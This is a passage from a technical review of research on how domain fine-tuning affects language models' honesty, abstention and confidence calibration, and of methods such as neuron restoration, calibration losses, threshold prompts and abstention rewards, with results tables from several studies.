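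General post-training seems to follow a similar pattern. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, trained probes on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish true statements from false ones. On six test sets, these probes worked about as well on the instruction-tuned version as probes trained on that version, with accuracy differing by −2.3 to +3.8 points. The direction in the hidden states that controls whether the model refuses harmful requests changed much more. Adding the instruction-tuned model's own refusal direction to its hidden states made it refuse all the harmless test prompts, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. Refusing a harmful request isn't the same as admitting ignorance, but the contrast fits the idea that training changes a model's judgement less than it changes how the model expresses that judgement.

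The rapid recovery is weaker evidence than the probes. On FalseQA, abstention training raised the fine-tuned model's F1 from 56.5% to 68.6%, but the gap between its refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions (the refusal difference) fell slightly, from 23.3 points to 20.9. Much of the recovery may therefore have come from the model refusing more questions of every kind, which a model could learn quickly without any self-knowledge.

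Recognising a false premise may also be easier for a model than recognising its own factual mistakes. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, fine-tuned three models on factual questions and trained probes on their hidden states to predict which answers were wrong. The probes showed no consistent improvement after fine-tuning, but signals from the models' outputs improved. For Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, the AUROC of the answer's total probability rose from 0.82 to between 0.87 and 0.89. Better error detection from a model's outputs therefore doesn't show that its hidden states separate right answers from wrong ones more clearly.

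### Restoring selected neurons

If only expression is damaged, retraining the whole model may be unnecessary. Shi and colleagues designed a repair called Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration (HCNR), which copies some of the original weights back into the fine-tuned model. A "neuron" here is one row of a weight matrix. The method uses 128 examples of honest behaviour and 128 from the domain:

1. For each neuron, calculate the average squared gradient of the loss on each set of examples. A large value means that small changes to the neuron strongly affect the loss.
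2. Give each neuron a priority equal to its honesty importance × log(honesty importance / task importance).
3. Select the half of the neurons in each weight matrix with the highest priority. Keep this selection only in the 40% of layers where fine-tuning changed the selected neurons most, relative to their original size.
4. Return those neurons, about 20% of the model's parameters, to their original values.
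5. Adjust the restored weights to compensate for the neurons that keep their fine-tuned values.

A neuron with an honesty importance of 4 and a task importance of 1 has a priority of 4 × ln 4, or about 5.5. With a task importance of 4, its priority would be zero, and with a task importance of 8, it would be −2.8. The method therefore tends not to change the neurons that matter most for the domain task.

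The compensation step is necessary because the restored neurons originally worked alongside others that have since changed. Suppose a neighbouring weight keeps a change of +0.2 from fine-tuning, and the inputs to it and the restored weight are equally large and have a correlation of 0.8. Setting the restored weight 0.16 below its original value minimises the squared error in their combined output, reducing it by 64%. HCNR calculates such a correction for each changed weight and adds them up. The sum is only approximately optimal when the changed weights affect one another's corrections.

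### How well the repair worked

The table shows averages over five honesty tests for the model fine-tuned on HotpotQA. ORPO is a preference-training method that needs no supervised warm-up, unlike the DPO recipe here.

| Method | F1 | Refusal difference | HotpotQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 52.0% | 31.1 points | 30.65% |
| Examples of abstention in the prompt | 25.6% | 14.3 | 30.65% |
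| Rehearsal: abstention examples mixed into domain training | 63.7% | 5.7 | 29.15% |
| Abstention training afterwards | 70.6% | 33.4 | 27.05% |
| DPO afterwards | 71.5% | 37.4 | 29.00% |
| ORPO afterwards | 70.3% | 39.9 | 29.60% |
| HCNR | 72.8% | 42.6 | 30.30% |

HCNR had the best average on both honesty measures and lost only 0.35 points of accuracy, compared with 3.6 for abstention training. It took about 4 minutes on one GPU, while abstention training and DPO, which each used 5,000 examples, took 9 and 43 minutes. Shi and colleagues report that HCNR recovered 33.25% of the lost honesty. Their main results compare the repaired model with the fine-tuned one but omit the original model's honesty scores, so readers can't tell from them how this percentage was calculated.

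On FalseQA, the test that Shi and colleagues used for their probes, HCNR raised F1 from 56.5% to 68.3% but lowered the refusal difference from 23.3 points to 17.6. If the test has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, these figures imply that the fine-tuned model declined about 50% of unanswerable questions and 26% of answerable ones. After the repair, it would have declined about 89% and 71%, and so refused most of the questions it should have answered.

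Rehearsal has the same fault in an extreme form, which is why its F1 score on FalseQA, described earlier, was misleading. By the same calculation, the rehearsal model declined 99% of the unanswerable questions and 97% of the answerable ones, yet its F1 was just over a point below HCNR's. On SelfAware, most questions are answerable, so refusing nearly every question produces many more unjustified refusals, and rehearsal's F1 was only 48.5%.

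HCNR did better on the other four tests. For example, it raised the refusal difference on questions about non-existent concepts from 13.8 points to 35.8. Results were similar after fine-tuning on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions with four options. But accuracy on MedMCQA was only about 10%, well below the 25% expected from random guessing. Either the models had to answer without seeing the options or the training had taught them little medicine, so this is weak evidence about repairing a competent medical model.

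Shi and colleagues also tested whether the choice of neurons mattered.

| Neurons restored | Compensation | F1 | Refusal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 52.0% | 31.1 points |
| Random | No | 54.2% | 23.0 |
| Selected | No | 66.0% | 33.1 |
| Random | Yes | 65.4% | 36.3 |
| Selected | Yes | 72.8% | 42.6 |

Selecting neurons helped, but restoring the selected neurons without compensation improved the refusal difference by only 2 points. Restoring random neurons with compensation improved it more. The results therefore don't show that a small, distinct group of neurons controls honesty.

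A successful repair also does not show that self-knowledge survived fine-tuning. HCNR copies original weights back into the model, so it could restore an ability that fine-tuning had destroyed. It requires the original weights, which a user who receives only the fine-tuned model may not have.

### Signs of a deeper change

Shen and colleagues, who developed SEAT, found that known and unknown questions became much harder to tell apart inside the model. They examined Llama3-8B-Instruct with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They took the hidden state of each question's last token at the final layer, calculated the directions from questions about things that don't exist, and plotted other questions along them.

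Before fine-tuning, well-known facts were grouped separately from the fictional contracts and fictional authors. After full fine-tuning on the contracts, all three groups overlapped. This overlap with known facts made sense for the contracts, which the model had learned, but not for the fictional authors, which it had never seen. LoRA also reduced the separation, while SEAT largely preserved it.

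Shen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning moves hidden states too far from their original positions, a change they call activation drift. They support this with a bound:

|A(fine-tuned) − A(original)| ≤ L × ‖W‖ × D

A is the model's average tendency to abstain, from 0 to 1, on questions it should decline. D is the average distance the final hidden states for those questions move during fine-tuning. W is the matrix that turns a final hidden state into logits, and ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in that state. L is the most the tendency to abstain can change per unit change in the logits.

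If L × ‖W‖ is 0.1, abstention can fall from 0.95 to 0.05 only if the hidden states move by at least 9 units on average. But hidden states could also move a long way without any loss of abstention. For an average movement of 20 units, the limit on the change in score is 2, which is uninformative because the score can't change by more than 1.

The bound also can't be used to tell whether the model has lost self-knowledge or only stopped expressing it. The model computes its output from the final hidden state, so that state has to change if the model starts answering questions it used to decline, whatever the cause. Shen and colleagues describe the bound as intentionally modest.

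They also prove that freezing weights cannot raise a related limit on drift if the learning rate stays the same. But in their experiments, sparse training used a learning rate two to three times as high as full fine-tuning. Updating a random fifth of the weights shortens a plain gradient step to about 45% of its full length. The step grows to about 89% if the learning rate is doubled and about 134% if it is tripled, so the proof doesn't guarantee less drift at the higher rate.

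Their measurements are more convincing. As they froze more of the Llama model's weights, hidden states for unseen questions moved less, while those for the training questions still moved considerably. The hidden states for unseen questions hardly moved along a direction associated with abstention.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The overlap in the plots is consistent with the probe results, because a PCA plot shows only a few of the thousands of dimensions in a hidden state, while a probe can use all of them. Suppose known and unknown questions differ by 1 unit along one direction, where each group has a standard deviation of 0.2, but both groups have a standard deviation of 10 along two other directions. PCA would plot the two widest directions and show complete overlap, while a probe could separate the groups almost perfectly. Shen and colleagues also calculated their directions from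 unanswerable questions alone, so the plots show how those questions vary among themselves, which may have little to do with how they differ from answerable ones.

The choice of layer also matters because the final layer's hidden state at the last token determines the first word of the reply. In the original model, known and unknown questions may be far apart there because the model answers the known ones and apologizes when asked the unknown ones. Once fine-tuning makes the model answer both, the two groups would move together even if earlier layers still distinguished them. The plots may therefore show a change in expression rather than a loss of self-knowledge.

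A change in a probe's score or in the direction it was meant to detect doesn't show whether a model has lost self-knowledge either. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes can still work on a model's successor even though that direction has rotated. A probe can also fail when no information has been lost. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) describes probes that scored 0.77 to 0.83 with the original prompt but only 0.16 to 0.73 after prompt adaptation. Meaningless padding of the same length caused a similar drop.

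However, the two studies also examined different kinds of damage. The model that Shi and colleagues probed had trained on general factual questions, and on average it still declined unanswerable questions 31 points more often than answerable ones. Shen and colleagues trained models to memorise a small set of facts almost perfectly, and full fine-tuning left no measurable abstention. Self-knowledge could therefore have survived in the first model but not in the second. The questions also differ, since a model may recognise a false premise from general knowledge, whereas an unfamiliar author's name can look much like a familiar one. To test directly whether self-knowledge survived in Shen and colleagues' fully fine-tuned model, one could train a probe on their original model to separate known facts from fictional authors, then apply it to the fine-tuned one.

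### Why abstention training worked in only one study

Shi and colleagues raised F1 considerably with abstention training, but R-Tuning, a related method, scored close to zero in most of Shen and colleagues' tests. The training examples probably explain the difference. Shi and colleagues used examples that replaced the answer with "I don't know", while R-Tuning keeps the answer and adds any doubt after it, so the model still learns to answer every question.

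Timing also differed, because Shi and colleagues taught abstention after the domain training and Shen and colleagues applied R-Tuning during it. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because Shen and colleagues also used experience replay during domain training, and it preserved much of the abstention because its examples contained refusals. Rehearsal, Shi and colleagues' equivalent method, produced even more refusals, but the model refused answerable questions almost as often as unanswerable ones. Replay may have caused over-refusal in Shen and colleagues' study too, since they report a check on well-known facts for SEAT but not for replay.

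### Does the model use what a probe reads?

A probe can show that a hidden state contains information, but the model may not use that information, and it may not reflect a judgement by the model. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether conclusions followed from given premises. A probe on its hidden states separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96. When they removed the premises, which made the logic impossible to check, a probe still reached 0.82. Much of the signal came from how plausible the conclusions sounded.

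Probes on FalseQA could benefit from similar cues, because false premises often sound odd. Fine-tuning doesn't change the wording of the questions, so a probe that relied on such cues might also transfer well from the original model to the fine-tuned one. Comparing the probes with a classifier that reads only the text would show how much of their success depends on wording.

The model that Villuri and colleagues tested answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions and was wrong on half of them. But the gap between its logits for "yes" and "no" ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89, so most of the information had reached the output. The gap was too high on every question, and changing only the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. If fine-tuning suppresses abstention in the same way, raising the logits of the tokens that begin a refusal might work as well as restoring a fifth of the weights.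 Shi and colleagues didn't include this method in their comparison.

Changing the hidden states and observing the answers is a better test of whether a model uses a signal. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, studied mathematics problems, many of them unsolvable because they lacked information or contradicted themselves. They trained one probe to predict whether a problem was solvable and another to predict whether the model would treat it as solvable. The two probes used different directions. On unsolvable problems, fabricated solutions differed from abstentions mainly along the second probe's direction, which again suggests a fault in expression.

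They then pushed the hidden states along these directions while the models wrote. This raised abstention in two Qwen models. In the smaller one, strong pushes along some directions also made it decline roughly 60% to 80% of solvable problems, up from 1%. Pushing only at tokens where the first probe detected an unsolvable problem greatly reduced this side effect. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Shi and colleagues had fine-tuned, and in a Gemma model, the pushes moved the hidden states but had no detectable effect on abstention. The Llama probe for solvability was fairly weak (AUROC 0.66), so it may have missed the direction that matters. Still, being able to read a signal in the hidden states clearly doesn't guarantee that changing it will change what the model says.

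The strongest causal evidence for blocked access concerns facts rather than abstention. In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) fine-tuned three models on question sets with different shares of facts that were new to the model. The more new facts the training data contained, the worse the models became at answering other factual questions. They then looked for features that changed steadily as the share of new facts rose, using sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into many features of which only a few are active at once.

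Strengthening or suppressing one of these features recovered some of the lost answers in the models trained only on new facts. A model fine-tuned on known facts could also give between 72% and 87% of the recovered answers. The facts had therefore remained in the weights, and fine-tuning had made them harder to retrieve. Dimakopoulos and colleagues gave their models no abstention training and counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, so their experiment can't show whether the ability to recognise unanswerable questions survives in the same way. An equivalent test for abstention would need to show that changing a feature increases refusals on unanswerable questions but not on answerable ones.

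## Transfer tests: does trained honesty hold in new domains and new kinds of question?

A model's stated confidence can mislead users in a new field even if its internal signal of whether it knows the answer carries over, because the same signal may correspond to a different chance of being right. Suppose a model learns to state 90% confidence when the signal is strong and 50% when it is weak, and both figures are accurate on the training questions. In a new field, its answers might be right 70% of the time when the signal is strong and 30% when it is weak. Its confidence would still rank the answers correctly, but its ECE would rise from 0 to 0.20. If a system released only answers above 80% confidence, 30% of the released answers would be wrong instead of 10%.

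A model can also learn a cue that applies to only one topic. If it gets most training questions about rare diseases wrong, it may learn to hedge whenever a rare disease comes up, a habit that won't help with questions about tax law.

*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B, after training on one clinical dataset, still ranked cases well on a second, but its confidence stayed close to the success rate of the first. Signals read from hidden states can also fail to transfer. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports no stable gain in calibration when a probe trained on one kind of question, such as factual recall, was applied to another, such as mathematics.

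### Training models to state their confidence

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tested transfer between fields and between two confidence tasks. In the first task, the model answers a question and states its confidence from 0 to 1. In the second, it sees two questions and picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as follows:

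1. Sample ten answers to each question. The share that match the most common answer is the consistency score.
2. Replace each score with the observed accuracy of answers at that score. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a consistency of 80% might become a target confidence of 35%.
3. Add random noise of up to 5 percentage points, so that the model doesn't learn just eleven fixed numbers.
4. Train the model to write its most common answer followed by the target confidence. For the comparison task, train it to pick the question with the higher consistency score.

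The target answers came from the model itself, and its accuracy hardly changed. Better answers therefore can't explain the changes in confidence.

The training questions came from MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and TriviaQA. The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence on new questions from those datasets and on three datasets it had not trained on, including MetaMedQA, which contains clinical cases, and LegalBench, which tests legal reasoning.

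| Test | ECE: before | Trained to state confidence | Trained on both tasks | AUROC: before | Trained to state confidence | Trained on both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.04 | — | 0.52 | 0.67 | — |
| GSM8K | 0.75 | 0.06 | — | 0.53 | 0.77 | — |
| TriviaQA | 0.42 | 0.08 | — | 0.75 | 0.86 | — |
| TruthfulQA | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| MetaMedQA | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
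| LegalBench | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Training improved the ranking of answers on all six tests, although by less on the unfamiliar ones. The improvement in confidence levels transferred much less well. When the model was trained and tested on the same dataset, ECE fell by an average of 0.57. On the three unfamiliar datasets it fell by 0.03, and on TruthfulQA it rose.

The choice of training questions may explain part of this difference. Steyvers and colleagues removed many questions that the model answered the same way every time, which left a harder set for both training and the familiar tests. The original model was overconfident, and its ECE of 0.75 on GSM8K means it got at most a quarter of those problems right. Such a low success rate left unusual room for improvement, and may also have taught the model to expect failure and so be too doubtful on TruthfulQA, where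 it was already fairly well calibrated.

Steyvers and colleagues also trained models to state the raw consistency score, without converting it to observed accuracy. The conversion lowered ECE by 0.27 on average but left AUROC essentially unchanged (a difference of −0.01), because it corrects the scores while largely preserving their order. Most of the model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones therefore came from consistency, which can be measured without an answer key. A developer entering a new field might be able to keep that ranking and refit only the conversion on labelled questions from that field, but the researchers did not test this.

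### From rating one answer to comparing two

Training on one confidence task did not reliably improve the other. Training GPT-4.1-mini on comparisons alone left the average ECE of its stated confidence unchanged on the unfamiliar datasets and lowered the AUROC by 0.02. Training it to state confidence made it slightly worse at picking the question with the more consistent answer, and no better at picking the one it would get right.

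This is surprising, because a model that can rate two questions separately should be able to compare the ratings. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns rating and comparing as separate routines. Training a model to state its confidence more accurately may therefore not improve related decisions, such as which question to pass to a human.

Stated confidence on the unfamiliar datasets was better after training on both tasks than after training on one. This was also true of Llama-3.1-70B, but its score for picking the more consistent answer was lower after training on both tasks (0.66) than after comparison training alone (0.69). The combined training set may have been larger, so the benefit might come from the amount of training as well as its variety.

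Reinforcement learning gives similarly mixed results. RLCR, described earlier, only partly corrected the model's confidence on other datasets. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), training on HotpotQA improved confidence estimates on medical case reasoning, but training on the medical cases did not improve them on HotpotQA.

### A calibration loss tested on other subjects

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, added a calibration term during fine-tuning. They found that examples the model already knows cause most of the overconfidence. When Llama3-8B trained on science questions it already knew, its accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while its confidence kept rising. On questions it did not know, accuracy and confidence rose together.

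CogCalib treats an example as known if its loss is below a threshold that it updates during training, and adds the calibration term only for known examples. One version uses label smoothing, and another uses an entropy penalty, which discourages the model from putting nearly all its probability on one output. The table shows ECE after training on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. The business and psychology questions come from MMLU.

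| Method | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | Business | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.184 | 0.234 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.099 | 0.159 | 0.161 | 0.213 |
| CogCalib, label smoothing | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.098 | 0.148 |
| CogCalib, entropy penalty | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.038 | 0.095 |

Accuracy stayed level or rose slightly, but it fell when the researchers applied the calibration term to every example. This supports treating known and unknown examples differently.

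CogCalib's results are some of the best evidence that an added term can outperform temperature scaling on new subjects, but temperature scaling seems to have performed unusually poorly in this comparison. A temperature fitted on similar questions usually brings average confidence close to accuracy, but here it removed only about a tenth of the calibration error on OpenBookQA. The comparison may therefore overstate CogCalib's advantage. In Xiao and colleagues' test on unfamiliar science questions, whether plain fine-tuning or temperature scaling ranked higher depended on the number of bins used to measure calibration error.

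The entropy penalty also gave a lower ECE on ARC-Challenge and business questions than on the training subject. The penalty may have left the model underconfident on OpenBookQA, where accuracy was highest, so that its confidence happened to match its accuracy on harder questions. If so, the penalty would lose part of its advantage on easier questions.

### Telling models the price of an error

A model that has learned to weigh its confidence against the penalty for an error should abstain more when that penalty rises. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 checkpoints from four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt told the model to answer only if its chance of being right was above a threshold t, a rule taken from Kalai and colleagues. In half the prompts, an extra line limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain". The table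 shows the average abstention rate on 500 factual questions.

| Prompt | No scoring rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At t = 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. With the line, abstention had little room to rise above 93%, but that can't fully explain why a higher t didn't increase it. Four other models abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and raising t increased their abstention by at most 3.4 points.

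Moon also gave the models the probability that their answer was right and asked whether to submit it. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, they averaged 0.037, so poor self-knowledge doesn't fully explain their behaviour either. In these models, abstention looks more like a learned response to certain wording than a judgement about risk. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, found a related pattern in medicine, where adding an option to abstain had far more effect than altering the questions. Moon's result may not hold for larger models, since the frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold, though not enough.

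Moon then trained OLMo 3 7B Instruct to follow the rule, using about 2,300 TriviaQA questions and thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold that it hadn't seen in training. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to more than 93%. Training with four thresholds made the answer rate fall as the threshold rose (64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75), but the request for brevity still stopped the model from abstaining.

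A control model trained on another model's record of right and wrong answers chose which questions to answer about as well as the model trained on its own record. The training therefore probably taught OLMo which questions are generally hard, rather than which ones it could answer itself. Qwen2.5-7B did better in a single run. At a threshold of 0.75, which was not used in training, it scored higher than it would have by abstaining on every question.

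Moon also applied the threshold outside the model. The model judged whether its own answer was right, and a formula fitted on labelled questions converted that judgement into a probability. When the formula was fitted on labels from the test questions, this method clearly beat the extra prompt line at t = 0.5. When it was fitted on TriviaQA and used on PopQA, it let through too many answers at t = 0.75 and scored worse than abstaining on every question. When it was fitted on PopQA and used on TriviaQA, it withheld too many answers but still beat the prompt line at t = 0.5.

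### Prompts and rewriting instead of training

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried to improve abstention with a prompt alone. In the prompt, they asked for a confidence score, announced a score of 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", and listed five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. Whenever a model abstained, they made it guess to see whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one.

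The table compares I-CALM with a baseline that releases the same number of answers in order of stated confidence, highest first. It shows the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld on PopQA.

| Model | Confidence ranking | I-CALM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 48 points | 44 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33 | 38 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 28 | 49 |

Zong and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 28.7%, but most of this comes from Llama. The full prompt beat simpler versions of itself on this measure in 14 of the 15 combinations of five models and three datasets, so its advantage over them isn't specific to one dataset.

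The models didn't follow the payoffs closely. With the standard payoffs, answering is worthwhile above 70% confidence. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer to 100 points moves that threshold above 99%, yet GPT-5 mini withheld about 47% of its wrong answers in both cases. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points increased the share of wrong answers withheld to 78%. Abstaining was then worth more than any right answer, but the model still gave 68% of its right answers. These results, like Moon's, suggest that a prompt can encourage caution without making a model calculate risk.

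Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, instead changed the wording after the model had answered. Their method, RALC, works in four steps:

1. Estimate the model's confidence, for example from the agreement among 20 sampled answers.
2. Correct the estimate with Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter curve to labelled answers.
3. Look up hedging phrases that convey the corrected confidence.
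4. Have another language model rewrite the answer using those phrases.

Yeh and colleagues fitted the correction on one dataset and tested it on others, using five models. With agreement among samples as the signal, the correction reduced ECE on average.

| Correction fitted on | Tested on MMLU | SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 31% | 34% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 30% | 59% | 50% |
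| TruthfulQA | 62% | 57% | 45% |

The correction helped in every case, and the one fitted on TruthfulQA worked better on MMLU than the one fitted on MMLU itself. Yeh and colleagues explain that a dataset with only a weak bias in confidence provides little signal for fitting the curve, while a dataset with a stronger bias in the same direction produces a stronger correction. The method could therefore do harm in a field where the bias runs the other way. The researchers also used other language models in place of human readers to score the hedges.

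A prompt or a rewrite can be applied after domain training without changing the model's weights. However, these experiments used general-purpose models, so they don't show whether either method can make up for honesty lost in domain fine-tuning.

### Medicine and law

Few studies in specialised fields measure calibration or abstention before and after domain training, and even fewer add an honesty objective. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical text. UltraMedical was more overconfident and slightly less accurate at choosing definitions of medical terms (74.1% against 76.1%). It was also worse at judging whether a term in a patient's notes was jargon (53.1% against 58.8%). In 367 of the 368 cases where only UltraMedical was wrong on this second task, it had labelled an ordinary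 term as jargon. It had apparently learned to treat words in a clinical setting as specialised, and a similar habit tied to topic could also distort hedging.

Evidence from questions about medical images is less direct. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.443 for a medically tuned model and 0.277 for a general one, but the two had different base models. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) reports that Platt scaling cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed questions and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open ones. The researchers fitted the correction on questions from the same datasets, so a developer working in one field may not need an added training objective to correct the level of confidence.

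*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested whether a model could identify what a cited legal case had decided. Each question offered five possible holdings and "none of these". In 1,670 of the 5,314 test questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with one from another case. Demir trained two versions of Qwen3-8B on 10,000 similar questions, one to give the correct answers and the other to match the probabilities of Jev, a commercial model that outputs a probability for each option instead of text.

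| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Chose "none" when the holding was missing | Chose "none" when it was present | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.6% | 78.2% | 58.1% | 0.504 |
| Trained on correct answers | 74.9% | 61.9% | 7.2% | 0.023 |
| Trained on Jev's probabilities | 63.8% | 68.8% | 24.6% | 0.025 |

Training on correct answers made the model well calibrated without an added honesty term. It also made abstention more selective, widening the gap between the two "none" rates from 20 points to 55. Training on Jev's probabilities made the model more cautious than training on correct answers did, but no better calibrated. The training data included questions with no correct holding, much like the mix of solvable and unsolvable mathematics problems described earlier. Each version comes from one training run, and the test questions closely resembled the training questions. If the right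 authority is missing more or less often in real legal work than in these questions, the same probabilities could be too high or too low.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) added an honesty objective in medicine. They used reinforcement learning to train two small models on medical exam questions, giving 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a varying reward for "I don't know". The third and fourth columns give the percentages of right, wrong and declined answers.

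| Reward for "I don't know" | Confidence needed to answer | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen-3-4B: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 38% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

With a reward of 0.3 for declining, Granite declined every question, while Qwen declined 41% and got 82% of its attempts right. Their starting accuracy may explain much of this difference. Before training, and without the option to decline, Granite got 47% of the questions right and Qwen 68%. At a threshold of 65%, a model with Granite's accuracy does best to decline everything unless it can identify which of its answers are more likely to be right.

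The effect of the same reward can also vary greatly by subject. After a supervised warm-up on examples of abstention, a reward of −0.25 led Granite to decline 8% of medical questions when it trained on medicine and 81% of mathematics problems when it trained on mathematics. The medical test had only about 100 questions, so a difference of a few points could be chance, but this gap is far too large for that. A developer would have to tune the reward again for each model and field.
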